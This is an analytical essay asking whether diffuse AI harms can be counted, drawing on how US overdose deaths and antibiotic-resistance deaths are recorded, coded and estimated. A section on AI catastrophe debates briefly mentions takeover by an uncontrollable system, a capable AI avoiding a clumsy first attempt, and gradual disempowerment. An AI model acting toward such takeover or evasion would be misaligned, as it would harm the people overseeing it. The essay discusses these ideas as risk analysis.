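# Why diffuse AI harms have no death toll, and what overdose deaths show about counting harm

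## The argument and the terms it uses

Every month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, estimates how many people in the country died of a drug overdose over twelve months. Its *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* reports these estimates by state and by drug, about four months after the deaths. For the year to March 2026, CDC put the total at 67,798. No office appears to publish a similar count of people whose judgment has weakened because they rely on AI systems, and nobody has settled what a person would have to lose to be counted.

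Overdose deaths, drug-resistant infections and the diseases that asbestos causes all grew for decades, without a single disaster, before governments did much about them. One explanation of why governments finally acted is that officials could count the harm and trace it to a cause. Critics of AI now describe harms that would also spread slowly. People might reason less well on their own or come to depend emotionally on a chatbot, and courts or scientific journals might gradually do their work worse. It is not yet clear whether anyone could count these harms and trace them to AI in the same way. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that studies what technology does to its users, wrote in 2026 that nobody yet has a "rigorous, credible way of evaluating what AI does to us". Its staff had spent years on the psychological risks of social media, and they say strong evidence of those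 risks came only after a generation had grown up on the platforms.

### The argument and its weak points

The worry that connects overdose statistics to AI has two premises and a conclusion, though people who hold it seldom set it out this way:

1. Governments acted on slow crises once somebody had counted the harm and attributed it to a cause.
2. Diffuse harms from AI do not produce counts of that kind.
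3. So diffuse harms from AI may keep growing without ever prompting action.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and as worded it is weaker than the argument needs. The conclusion follows only if a count is necessary for governments to act, or close to necessary. Even if governments did act after the numbers came in, the numbers may have been enough by themselves, or they may have been necessary but worked only alongside other things. The numbers and the action may also have both followed from something else, such as a lawsuit or a campaign by victims' families.

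This affects which historical evidence counts against the argument. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million worldwide and observes that governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. This shows that a count can fail to prompt preventive action, which if anything makes the outlook for uncounted harms worse. Cases of action without a count are much stronger evidence against premise 1. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of nuclear weapons: governments understood what the bomb could do before they had seen one explode. This is good evidence against the idea that people must die first, but weaker evidence against premise 1, because the danger lay in a single enormous event that any politician could picture, and diffuse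 harm has no such event.

Another objection to premise 1 is that counting can delay action. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader on the regulation of toxic substances. Nader thought that ever more precise quantification could become a permanent reason to postpone action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. If Nader was right, a regulator who waits for a good estimate may be doing what the product's makers want.

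Objections to premise 2 depend on whether "do not" means "do not yet" or "cannot". The Center for Humane Technology takes the hopeful view that shared methods and access to data would solve the measurement problem, which implies that the numbers are missing because the field is young. The pessimistic view is that some of these harms have no natural unit to count, so no amount of money or data would produce a total the public could follow.

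Someone can also accept both premises and still resist the conclusion, since action might come by another route. *Warning shots* suggests that job losses could turn voters against AI without a catastrophe, and rules written in response to unemployment might happen to limit the slower harms too. A more basic objection is that there may be little harm in the first place, since the count would also be missing if people's judgment were fine. The argument needs separate evidence that the harms are real and increasing, but it also holds that such evidence is hard to get.

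### Slow violence and legibility

One of two older ideas behind this argument is slow violence. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011) used this name for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, dispersed across time and place, so that people typically do not see it as violence. His cases are mostly environmental. For example, the United States carried out sixty-seven nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, the last in 1958, and well into the 1980s women there were still giving birth to infants so deformed that they lived only a few hours. Nixon argues that such casualties usually pass "untallied and unremembered", which makes it much harder to secure effective laws for prevention and redress.

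So far this supports premise 1. But Nixon's book is about writers, and he mainly seeks stories and images strong enough to make people feel slow damage, rather than better statistics. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* did this for the pesticide DDT in 1962. If Nixon is right, counting is probably just one of several ways to make harm visible.

The other idea is legibility, from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. A government that wants to vaccinate or tax people must first identify and count them, which requires, in Scott's words, "the invention of units that are visible". Surnames and land registers are two such inventions. *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott's 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, gives the example of a Connecticut road that is called the Guilford Road in Durham and the Durham Road in Guilford. Those names work well locally but could confuse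 an ambulance dispatcher from elsewhere, whereas state maps use a single name, Route 77.

Scott wrote largely as a critic of legibility, and his criticism applies to any attempt to count harm. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings, and their health suffered for more than a century. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured forests only by their timber yield, then planted forests to suit that measurement, in straight rows of a single species. These forests did well for nearly a century and then sickened. An official figure for harm from AI would carry both risks. Companies might improve the figure without reducing the harm, and people might overlook whatever it left out.

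### What a count is made of

*Diffuse harm* is harm spread thinly over many people and years, with no single event that marks it. An everyday example is traffic noise that takes a few minutes of sleep a night from everyone on a street. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* contrasts an automated hiring system that visibly rejects a candidate outright with one that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. The second may do as much damage over time, but far less visibly.

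*Legible evidence* is evidence that officials and the public can understand at a glance, such as an annual number of deaths from a named cause. Another example is the hygiene rating in a restaurant window, which passers-by can use even though it conveys far less than the cook knows about the kitchen.

The remaining terms describe how investigators produce such evidence, and an outbreak of illness after a wedding lunch can illustrate them all. Suppose a hundred guests attend and some fall ill. An investigator first needs a *case definition*, a written rule for what counts as an instance of the harm, such as any guest who vomited within two days of the meal. A guest who had only a headache would not be a case. The investigator also needs an *exposure record* of who came into contact with the suspected cause, how much and when. Here it lists who ate the chicken, and perhaps how many helpings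 they had. If sixty guests ate it, the other forty are the *comparison group*, similar people who were not exposed, or were exposed less. The investigator measures the harm by comparing the two groups.

Now suppose that thirty of the sixty people who ate the chicken fell ill, and so did two of the forty who didn't. The 5 percent rate among those who didn't eat it is an estimate of the *baseline*, which is how much of the outcome would have occurred without the suspected cause. At that rate, three of the sixty who ate the chicken would have fallen ill anyway, so the chicken accounts for about twenty-seven of the thirty cases.

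That last step is *attribution*, linking a counted harm to a cause, and it can be done for a group or for one person. For the whole party, the investigator can say with some confidence that the chicken made about twenty-seven people ill. For any one sick guest who ate it, the investigator can say only that the chicken was probably responsible, at odds of about nine to one, because nobody can tell which three guests would have been ill anyway. A laboratory test that found the same bacteria in the guest and the chicken would reduce the doubt, but many harms have no such test.

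The wedding is an easy case because everything happened at one meal. Each part is harder to supply when the harm is weakened judgment instead of vomiting. The case definition would have to distinguish a person who has lost an ability from one who has sensibly stopped using it. The companies that run the chatbots hold the fullest exposure records, and the Center for Humane Technology complains that they almost certainly study their users' welfare but do not publish the data or detailed methods. The comparison group shrinks as more people take up the technology, which can happen quickly. The Center notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. People also made poor judgments before chatbots existed, and unless somebody measured how poor, later researchers have to reconstruct that baseline.

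### Three meanings of "no body count"

People who say that AI has no body count may mean any of three things, and the argument fares differently under each.

"No death toll" may mean that nobody has died. A railway signal can be faulty for months without causing a collision, and an AI system can give dangerous medical advice that a pharmacist catches every time. The correct total is then zero, which is somewhat reassuring about the past but less so about the future, because a busy pharmacist might miss an error.

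They may instead mean that people die and nobody records the link. If someone takes a fatal dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, US statistics could list the death as an accidental poisoning, under a code that gives the manner of death but not the source of the advice. The Milwaukee Independent's *Why AI-related deaths in the U.S. remain uncounted despite danger to humans* asserts that no government agency, international watchdog or industry group keeps a public database of deaths attributable to AI. A regional news outlet is weak evidence for such a broad claim, which is true at most of a dedicated count. Lauri Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public databases of AI incidents and found enough fatal or near-fatal cases to sort into five categories, from robots to conversational agents. But these databases hold only the cases that somebody noticed and submitted, so they fall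 far short of a national total. Under this meaning, premise 2 is true for now, but better record-keeping could make it false.

The last possibility is that the harm does not kill people. Students who never learn to build an argument and citizens who stop trusting the courts do not die as a result, so even a well-run death registry will never record these losses. Premise 2 is strongest in this case. Anyone who wants a count has to find another unit, perhaps a test score or an error rate, and then persuade the public to care about it as they would about deaths.

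One harm can fall under more than one of these meanings. If doctors who rely on software gradually lose the ability to spot a tumor unaided, the loss of skill kills nobody by itself, but a patient whose tumor is missed when the software fails may well die, and the death certificate will list cancer as the cause.

### Why the question comes up in debates on AI catastrophe

Many people who worry about AI expect a warning. *Warning shots* reports that many assume governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until a system causes serious damage, on the scale of Chernobyl, and that some even hope for such an event. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes governments as often reactive by design and suggests that pauses or mandatory oversight may be open for discussion only after a concrete incident. Lawmakers can defend a response to an actual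 failure much more easily than action based on a forecast.

Others doubt that a useful warning will come. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in *Will there be warning shots?*, that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion by listing what an event needs if it is to prompt an effective response. Among other things it must come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, and look to the public like something AI caused. Even a pandemic could fail on the last point. A pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no sign of it, and scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from. (Attribution in that essay means public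 perception, and the essay says it is not critical that AI was really responsible. For a statistician that is the whole question.)

Diffuse harm isn't sudden. The essay compares people to a frog in slowly heating water, because they get used to each small change and never experience a moment that makes them reconsider. It concludes that society might wake up without a sudden event, but that this "seems much harder".

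Some researchers think an AI catastrophe could itself develop gradually. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive route, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions erode economic and political structures until some trigger causes a collapse. In a related idea, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over their own institutions step by step. Both are hypotheses about the future, and no record of past harm could confirm them yet. But if the accumulative route is possible, the first unmistakable event may be the trigger, which would come too late to serve as a warning.

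Overdose deaths were not a single sudden event either. They happened one at a time, in different towns, and most of the public saw each as a private misfortune. If premise 1 is right, the published total gave people something to react to, as a single disaster does for other dangers. The strength of that idea depends partly on what the total includes.

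## How an overdose death is counted

CDC's total covers every death in the fifty states and the District of Columbia whose underlying cause is drug poisoning, whether the drug was heroin or an antidepressant, and whether or not the person meant to die. It excludes alcohol poisoning. The definition is simple, but a death passes through several offices before it reaches the total. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* (Slavova, Delcher and colleagues, 2019) points out that no single agency checks the quality of the whole process.

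### From one death to the national total

State laws send poisoning deaths to a coroner or a medical examiner, the local official who decides why someone died. Medical examiners are usually physicians, but coroners often are not, because many places elect them and only four states require them to have a medical degree. *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong* (Peppin, Coleman et al., 2021) describes the rules in Georgia, where a candidate for coroner must be at least 25, a registered voter and a high school graduate, with no felony conviction. In 2016 one of Georgia's 154 coroners was a physician, and others worked as farmers or hairdressers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reviewed thousands of the state's death certificates and found almost three dozen shooting victims whose deaths coroners had attributed to natural causes, even though a gunshot leaves much more visible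 evidence than an overdose.

The coroner in this example sends blood to a laboratory. The United States has no nationally accepted standard for these tests, and practice varies. Slavova and colleagues cite a survey in which about 75 percent of offices always requested tests for opioids other than heroin and fentanyl, and between 51 and 75 percent always requested tests for heroin and fentanyl. A drug goes unrecorded if the laboratory doesn't test for it. Kentucky began testing routinely for gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain and seizures, in July 2014. The share of the state's overdose victims found to have gabapentin in their bodies rose from 2.9 percent in 2013 to 17 percent in 2014, mostly because of the new test.

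Suppose the laboratory finds fentanyl, the sedative alprazolam, nicotine and the ordinary painkiller acetaminophen. Under CDC guidance, the coroner lists only the drugs that caused or contributed to the death, so the nicotine and probably the acetaminophen stay off the certificate. Fentanyl and alprazolam both suppress breathing, and usually nobody can separate the part each one played. By custom, certifiers list every such drug present in more than trace amounts. The coroner must also choose a manner of death, such as accident, suicide or undetermined, and local practice varies widely. In 2016 Maryland classified 68 percent of its drug poisoning deaths as undetermined, compared with 1 percent in Connecticut and Massachusetts.

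Sometimes the certifier is wrong. *Cause of Death?* (Roth, 2025) recounts the case of Cayne Miceli, who died in 2009 after guards at a New Orleans jail strapped her to a metal bed. A pathologist saw needle marks on her arms and blamed drugs for her death before the laboratory tests were finished. The tests found no drugs, and the marks came from medical needles. Her father arranged a second autopsy, which concluded that she had died because she was tied down flat during a severe asthma attack. Most families never get a second autopsy, so nobody knows how many such errors remain in death records.

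From the coroner, the certificate goes to the state's vital records office, which sends the wording on to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), a part of CDC. NCHS turns the words into codes from the tenth revision of the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10), a World Health Organization system that most countries use. Each death gets one code for its underlying cause. For drug poisoning the code depends on intent:

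- X40 to X44 for an accident
- X60 to X64 for suicide
- X85 for homicide
- Y10 to Y14 where the certifier could not tell

NCHS then adds codes from T36 to T50 for the drugs. For the woman in the kitchen, it records one of the accident codes, plus T40.4 for fentanyl and T42.4 for alprazolam.

CDC adds up all four groups of underlying causes, so Maryland's frequent use of "undetermined" does not change the total. This death counts toward both synthetic opioids and sedatives like alprazolam, which is why the counts for individual drugs do not add up to the total. Each count gives the number of deaths that a drug was involved in, which may be well above the number it would have caused alone.

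Until the toxicology results come back, NCHS usually files the death under R99, a code for unspecified causes, so it isn't counted as an overdose. CDC corrects for this in its monthly estimates. If earlier counts at the same stage were 90 percent complete, its statisticians would multiply the new count by about 1.1. *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that CDC had received reports of 68,632 overdose deaths for 2025 and predicted 69,973, a correction of about 2 percent. The correction matters more in places with many open investigations, where the raw count can be as much as 30 percent too low. Final figures typically come out eleven months after the year ends, according to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2025).

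US overdose deaths fell about 40 percent from their peak of 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the twelve months to April 2026, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (2026) by Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina. The latest total is still 19.5 deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 1.1 in 1979. *U.S. overdose deaths drop 12%, per CDC estimates* (Jennings, 2026) compares the years to March 2025 and March 2026 and shows that deaths fell in 842 counties and rose in 430. Jennings could not tell whether deaths had risen or fallen in nearly half of all counties, because CDC withholds the exact number wherever it is between one and nine.

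### The codes before and after 1999

Until the end of 1998, US statisticians used the ninth revision of the classification, in which accidental deaths from heroin and from prescription opioids shared a single code, "opiates and related narcotics". The code therefore couldn't be used to tell the two kinds of death apart.

Having one code for legal and illegal opioids was a problem while prescribing was growing. In the late 1980s pain specialists began to argue that the risk of addiction should not stop doctors from prescribing opioids for chronic pain, and prescriptions rose steeply over the next decade. Deaths under the shared code rose too. Some states and counties noticed a problem and published their own figures, but those also mixed legal and illegal drugs. In 1998 the national file showed that more people were dying from opioids but not which ones, so a reader could easily have assumed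 that the cause was heroin.

ICD-10 gave heroin its own code. In *Increasing deaths from opioid analgesics in the United States*, Paulozzi, Budnitz and Xi (2006) of the CDC used the new codes to search death certificates from 1999 to 2002 for the drugs behind the rise. The number of certificates listing opioid analgesics (opioid painkillers) rose 91 percent, from 2,891 to 5,528. Those listing cocaine rose 23 percent and those listing heroin 12 percent. By 2002 the painkillers appeared on more certificates than either illegal drug, and deaths that involved them without heroin or cocaine made up half of the increase.

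It is unlikely that certifiers merely became better at naming painkillers. If they had, the number of certificates with an unspecified drug should have fallen, but it rose by 61 percent, somewhat faster than the total.

Paulozzi and colleagues also had a record of exposure to opioids. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, requires manufacturers and distributors to report how many grams of each opioid they ship to pharmacies, hospitals and other outlets. Because the drugs differ in strength, the researchers converted these sales into equivalent amounts of oral morphine. They could then compare the rise in deaths with the rise in sales for each type of opioid that the codes distinguished.

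| Opioids, 1999 to 2002 | Rise in mentions on certificates | Rise in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine and similar drugs | 57% | 70% |
| Fentanyl and meperidine | 104% | 118% |
| Methadone | 213% | 175% through pharmacies and other outlets, 43% through addiction treatment programs |

Methadone is the most informative row. Doctors prescribe it for pain, and clinics use it to treat heroin addiction. The extra deaths fit a problem with pain prescribing much better than one with the clinics, though a reader in 2002 might well have blamed the clinics. Clinics were handing out only 43 percent more methadone, while sales through other outlets had nearly tripled.

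The match is still fairly weak evidence of cause. It covers three types of drug at two points in time, with no comparison group, and the sales records were national, so they could not show whether the people who died had prescriptions. Even the new codes did not separate oxycodone, the drug in the heavily marketed OxyContin, from codeine. Oxycodone sales rose 130 percent while codeine sales fell slightly, but both drugs share the code T40.2, so the codes could not show whether oxycodone deaths had risen with sales. Paulozzi and colleagues concluded only that prescriptions "may have inadvertently contributed" to the increase, and their most recent data on deaths were four years old when they published.

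A category can also go out of date. Counting deaths under code T40.4, which covers fentanyl, as prescription opioid deaths was reasonable when most fentanyl came from drug companies. Around 2013, illegally made fentanyl began to enter the market in large amounts, and ICD-10 has no way to separate it from the medical product. CDC kept including T40.4 in its figure for prescription opioid deaths for some years. The error varied by state. In 2016, the code appeared in more than 80 percent of the deaths that met CDC's definition in New Hampshire and Massachusetts, but in less than 20 percent in Nevada and Utah. Peppin and colleagues, harsh critics of the agency, argue that the mistake kept officials focused on doctors and their patients when the danger had moved elsewhere. CDC researchers later proposed a narrower definition that left T40.4 out.

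CDC now also publishes *Provisional drug overdose death counts for specific drugs*, for which its staff search the original wording of death certificates for drug names instead of relying on the codes. This can separate oxycodone deaths from codeine deaths, but not when the certifier wrote only "drug overdose".

### Certificates that name no drug

The economist Christopher Ruhm found that about a quarter of the certificates for drug deaths in 2012 named no specific drug. These deaths are included in the national total, but not in the count for any particular drug. In *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, Ruhm (2016) tried to work out which drugs the certificates would have named.

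Ruhm used places where certifiers name drugs to estimate what certificates elsewhere leave out. He first calculated the share of each county's overdose certificates that named at least one drug. He then used a probit model, a kind of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the chance that a certificate mentioned an opioid painkiller depended on that share. The model also accounted for the region, the day of the week, and the dead person's age, sex, race, education and marital status. In symbols, the chance is Φ(α + βS + γX), where S is the county's share, X stands for the other variables, and Φ converts the result into a probability. After estimating α, β and γ from the real certificates, Ruhm set S to 1 for every death, as if every certificate named a drug, and averaged the new probabilities.

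In 2012 there were 41,502 drug deaths, and 16,007 of the certificates, or 38.6 percent, mentioned an opioid painkiller. With S set to 1, the share rises to 54.3 percent, or about 22,500 deaths. That is some 6,500 more than the certificates show, though nobody can identify the additional deaths individually.

A much cruder method gives a similar answer. About 51 percent of the 2012 certificates that named any drug listed an opioid painkiller. If the same was true of the rest, the total number of deaths involving these painkillers would be about 21,100. A team led by Jeannine Buchanich made essentially this assumption for each state and year, and estimated that the count of accidental opioid deaths between 1999 and 2015 could have been about 70,000 too low. Both methods assume that people whose certificates name no drug died of much the same causes as similar people whose certificates name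 one. Slavova and colleagues call such assumptions reasonable but hard to verify. Ruhm's margin of error, less than one percentage point either way, does not account for the possibility that these assumptions are wrong.

The gaps were worst in certain states. Ruhm compared ten states that seldom named drugs, among them Pennsylvania and Alabama, with eleven that nearly always did, including Massachusetts and New York. The two groups had similar overall rates of drug death in 2012, at 14.1 and 13.4 per 100,000, but opioid painkillers appeared on 24.7 percent of certificates in the first group and 52.1 percent in the second. Ranking states by recorded painkiller deaths would therefore have made Pennsylvania look far better than it was. How a state organizes death investigations seems to matter. Slavova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which states with a centralized medical examiner named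 drugs on 92 percent of certificates on average, compared with 62 percent in states that relied on local coroners. NCHS can offer training and a model form, but Roth explains that it can't make a state adopt the form, replace its coroners or pay for better investigations.

More complete death certificates can make deaths from a drug appear to rise. South Carolina's reported death rate from prescription opioids nearly doubled, from 4.7 per 100,000 in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. Most of the apparent rise came from a change in January 2014, when the state started collecting the names of the drugs for every death. The share of certificates that named a drug jumped from 57.7 to 94.4 percent. A sudden jump like this is easy to spot, but if records improved gradually over ten years, the reported rate would rise slowly, just as it would if the problem were getting worse.

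Even with perfect death certificates, two researchers can count correctly and get different totals. For 1999, Paulozzi and colleagues counted 2,891 deaths involving opioid painkillers, and Ruhm counted 4,030 from the same national data. The totals differ because Paulozzi and colleagues counted only accidental deaths under two of the codes, while Ruhm also included suicides and deaths of undetermined intent.

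All of this affects the overall total much less than the figures for particular drugs, because the total doesn't depend on anyone naming the right drug. State epidemiologists therefore recommend comparing states by their total overdose rates, though the total can still be wrong, as the Miceli case shows.

### Why the deaths fell

The monthly totals show fairly precisely when deaths began to fall, but not why. In 2026, researchers using much the same death records reached quite different conclusions about the cause.

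In January 2026, Vangelov and colleagues suggested in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that fentanyl had become scarcer and weaker, possibly because China had acted against companies that sold the ingredients. DEA figures showed the purity of fentanyl powder falling from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Reddit users complained more about shortages in mid-2023. Deaths also fell in Canada around the same time, although its drug policies are very different.

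The part about China is the weakest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) notes that the two governments announced their joint crackdown in November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the paper, thinks China may have started earlier without announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts it because Beijing would have wanted the credit.

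The broader claim of a supply shock does not depend on China. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* by looking at regions instead of the whole country. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen while fentanyl was getting stronger. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the DEA's purity figure doubled, but the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths fell 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 percent. Over the following year purity and deaths fell together in all four regions, which is consistent with the theory, but many other things also changed in the years after the pandemic. As a check, the researchers compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, neither of which makes drugs more toxic, and found stronger raw correlations (0.63 and −0.73) than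 the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity.

This seriously weakens the purity evidence, though it may do less to weaken the idea of a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues also argue that the DEA figures do not represent the country, partly because in 2023 and 2024 the agency favored samples from large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. If that is right, purity on the street may not have doubled, and the mismatch in the first period matters less. The two periods were also short, at fifteen and twelve months.

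Researchers also disagree about when the fall began. By Dasgupta's count, deaths had peaked in 45 states before the middle of 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a single national cause that arrived that summer. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) reports a nationwide break in the same period, when deaths began to fall faster where they were already falling and started to fall where they were still rising. (Peter Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock paper.) The two descriptions could both be accurate if a shock in 2023 sped up a decline that had other causes.

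Midgette and Reuter doubt two popular explanations that credit policy for halving fentanyl deaths in about two years. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in 2023, but an early study found that only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it. The share of naloxone-related ambulance calls in which someone had given the drug before the crew arrived rose only from about 16 to 20 percent. The government also made it easier to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose by more than a quarter, but the number of patients barely changed. Midgette and Reuter think both measures saved lives, but too few to explain such a large drop in deaths.

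Deaths may also have fallen because fewer people were at risk. In the CDC study *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025) estimate that the number of people exposed to overdose through drug use had been shrinking since 2015, but that fentanyl hid the improvement by making each person's use more dangerous. By their model, 109,783 more people would have died of opioid overdoses between 2016 and 2023 if the exposed population had stayed the same size. On this account, deaths fell once fentanyl had spread nearly everywhere and the risk per person stopped climbing.

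That estimate depends on the number of people who use illegal opioids, which nobody knows well. The national household survey implies about 816,000 fentanyl users in 2023. Midgette and Reuter consider this a vast underestimate, partly because many people take fentanyl unknowingly in other drugs. Paulozzi and colleagues could compare deaths with sales because the law made companies report what they sold. Smuggled drugs have no such sales records, and the government has let several substitute sources of data lapse. The DEA stopped giving outside researchers its detailed data on drug prices and purity in 2017. A program that interviewed people under arrest about their drug use ended in 2013, and one that collected data from hospital emergency departments stopped in 2010 and later resumed on a much smaller scale. Over the same years, the government got faster at counting deaths, and in 2022 CDC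 cut its reporting delay from six months to four. Midgette and Reuter call the decline "largely a puzzle".

In the West, urine tests offer a partial substitute. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) uses results from patients in addiction treatment. Fentanyl concentrations in the region fell 59 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then more than tripled by the third quarter of 2026. Among the region's fentanyl deaths, evidence of counterfeit pills became rarer, and evidence of powder, which is generally stronger, became much more common. Several western states have seen overdose deaths rise since late 2024, and a stronger supply probably explains some of that rise. But people in treatment are not typical of the people who die, and concentrations in the tests were still falling in the other three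 regions.

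## Deaths that are calculated: resistant infections and asbestos

Every overdose death in CDC's total has a death certificate on which someone attributed the death to a drug. Many other well-known death tolls are not based on such certificates. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria kill a great many people, but doctors very rarely mention them on death certificates, as de Kraker and Lipsitch point out in *Burden of Antimicrobial Resistance* (2021). Even if doctors did, standard mortality statistics would lose much of the information, because they assign each death to a single underlying cause. For example, the statistics record a death from cancer when a cancer patient catches a bloodstream infection through the line that delivers chemotherapy and dies of sepsis, the organ failure that a severe infection can cause (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance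 1990–2021*, 2024).

Epidemiologists therefore calculate how many people resistance kills. These are *statistical deaths*, which are known from a calculation over a population but can't be matched to particular people. Ruhm's 6,500 additional painkiller deaths were similar, except that a certifier had already attributed each one to some drug.

### Attributable and associated deaths

Suppose a hundred patients have a resistant infection and thirty of them die. Resistance did not cause all thirty deaths, because some of these patients would have died of the infection even if the usual antibiotics had worked, and some were ill enough to die without any infection. Say twenty of the thirty would still have died if the infection had been treatable, and five would still have died if they had never caught it.

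Compared with a treatable infection, there are ten extra deaths (30 − 20), which researchers call *attributable* to resistance. Compared with no infection, there are twenty-five extra deaths (30 − 5). Researchers call these twenty-five, which include the first ten, *associated* with resistance.

Resistance contributed to 4.95 million deaths in 2019, including 1.2 million that it caused directly. A press release from the University of Oxford (2024) described the larger figure as "a further 4.95 million", so a reader could mistakenly add the two and get more than six million.

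De Kraker and Lipsitch suggest choosing the comparison according to the intervention being considered. A new antibiotic makes a resistant infection treatable, so in the example it could prevent at most the ten attributable deaths. A vaccine against the infection could prevent all twenty-five. Many real policies fall between these two cases, so the researchers recommend publishing both numbers as bounds.

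The comparison with a treatable infection also assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the patient would have been infected either way. Surgeons give antibiotics before bowel operations to prevent infection. If the bacteria resist the drug, the patient may develop an infection that the drug would otherwise have prevented. All twenty-five deaths would then be due to resistance, and the attributable figure of ten would be much too low.

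Some evidence suggests that outside surgery too, resistant infections add to treatable ones rather than replacing them. In Oxfordshire, bloodstream infections with the gut bacterium *E. coli* rose by 30 percent in 2006 and 2007, as resistant cases doubled and treatable cases held steady. De Kraker and Lipsitch cite similar findings for several other bacteria, though for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, the evidence suggests that resistant infections do replace treatable ones.

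The associated figure, by contrast, can overstate how many deaths resistance causes. In a *Lancet* paper excerpted by HIFA (2026), a health information forum, Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a substantial portion of the patients whose deaths are associated with resistance never received the correct antibiotic. The doctor may have made the wrong diagnosis, the family may have been unable to afford the drug, or the pills may have been fake. Someone who dies of a resistant infection without taking any antibiotic counts as an associated death, but would probably have died even if the strain had been treatable.

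### The global estimates and their gaps

The latest global figures are for 2021. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that 4.71 million deaths that year were associated with bacterial resistance (uncertainty range 4.23 to 5.19 million), of which 1.14 million were attributable to it (1.00 to 1.28 million). CDC estimates overdose deaths about four months after they happen, but in November 2026 the head of the World Health Organization's department for antimicrobial resistance was still relying on the 2021 resistance figures (quoted in Shetty, 2026, *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*).

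The researchers calculate each estimate by multiplying a series of figures. They start with the total number of deaths in each country, then estimate what share involved sepsis, what kinds of infection were responsible, which bacteria caused those infections and how often the bacteria were resistant. The last step uses the relative risk, here the risk of dying from a resistant infection divided by the risk of dying from a treatable one.

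Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 sepsis deaths. If 40 percent began as pneumonia, and one species of bacterium caused a tenth of those, that species accounts for 400 deaths. If half of those 400 fatal infections were resistant, 200 deaths are associated with resistance. If resistant infections are also one and a half times as deadly as treatable ones, a third of the 200 deaths would not have happened with a treatable strain, so about 67 are attributable to resistance.

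The calculation does not account for patients who would have died without any infection, like the five in the earlier example. It in effect assumes that everyone whose death involved sepsis would otherwise have lived, which probably makes the associated figure somewhat too high, particularly for the very old and very ill.

The study draws on 520 million records, but they are spread very unevenly. The models that estimate how often a death involves sepsis use data from 23 countries, and the researchers apply the results to all 204 countries and territories. Seven of those had no data for any step. Data on resistance before 2000 are so sparse that the estimates for those years depend heavily on modeled trends. There was also too little data to estimate the relative risk separately for each place and age group, so the researchers assumed it was the same across places and ages.

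A large hospital study has since given reason to doubt that assumption. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) reports that researchers followed 9,496 patients with severe hospital infections in 41 hospitals across Asia. Within 28 days, 37.7 percent of the patients with resistant infections died, compared with 30.0 percent of those with treatable ones. Resistance raised the risk of death most in lower-middle-income countries and made little or no difference in high-income ones. After adjusting for age, underlying illness, severity and several other differences between the patients, the researchers concluded that resistance accounted for 19.8 percent of deaths from these infections, compared with the 10.5 percent implied by earlier modeling.

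This doesn't mean the global total should double, because the study covered only bloodstream infections and pneumonia that patients caught through health care, which are among the most dangerous kinds of infection. AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter for people who develop antibiotics, acknowledges valid concerns about how far the results generalize. The results do suggest that the global estimates are least reliable in poorer countries, where most of the deaths occur.

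A calculated total can also stay nearly level while the underlying problem gets worse. Annual deaths associated with resistance rose only from 4.78 million in 1990 to 4.94 million in 2019. Naghavi and colleagues found that a larger and older population added about 2.5 million deaths, increasing bacterial resistance added 675,000, and better prevention and treatment of sepsis removed about 3.1 million. The total then fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because distancing during the pandemic reduced the spread of bacteria, or because COVID-19 killed people who would otherwise have died of bacterial infections.

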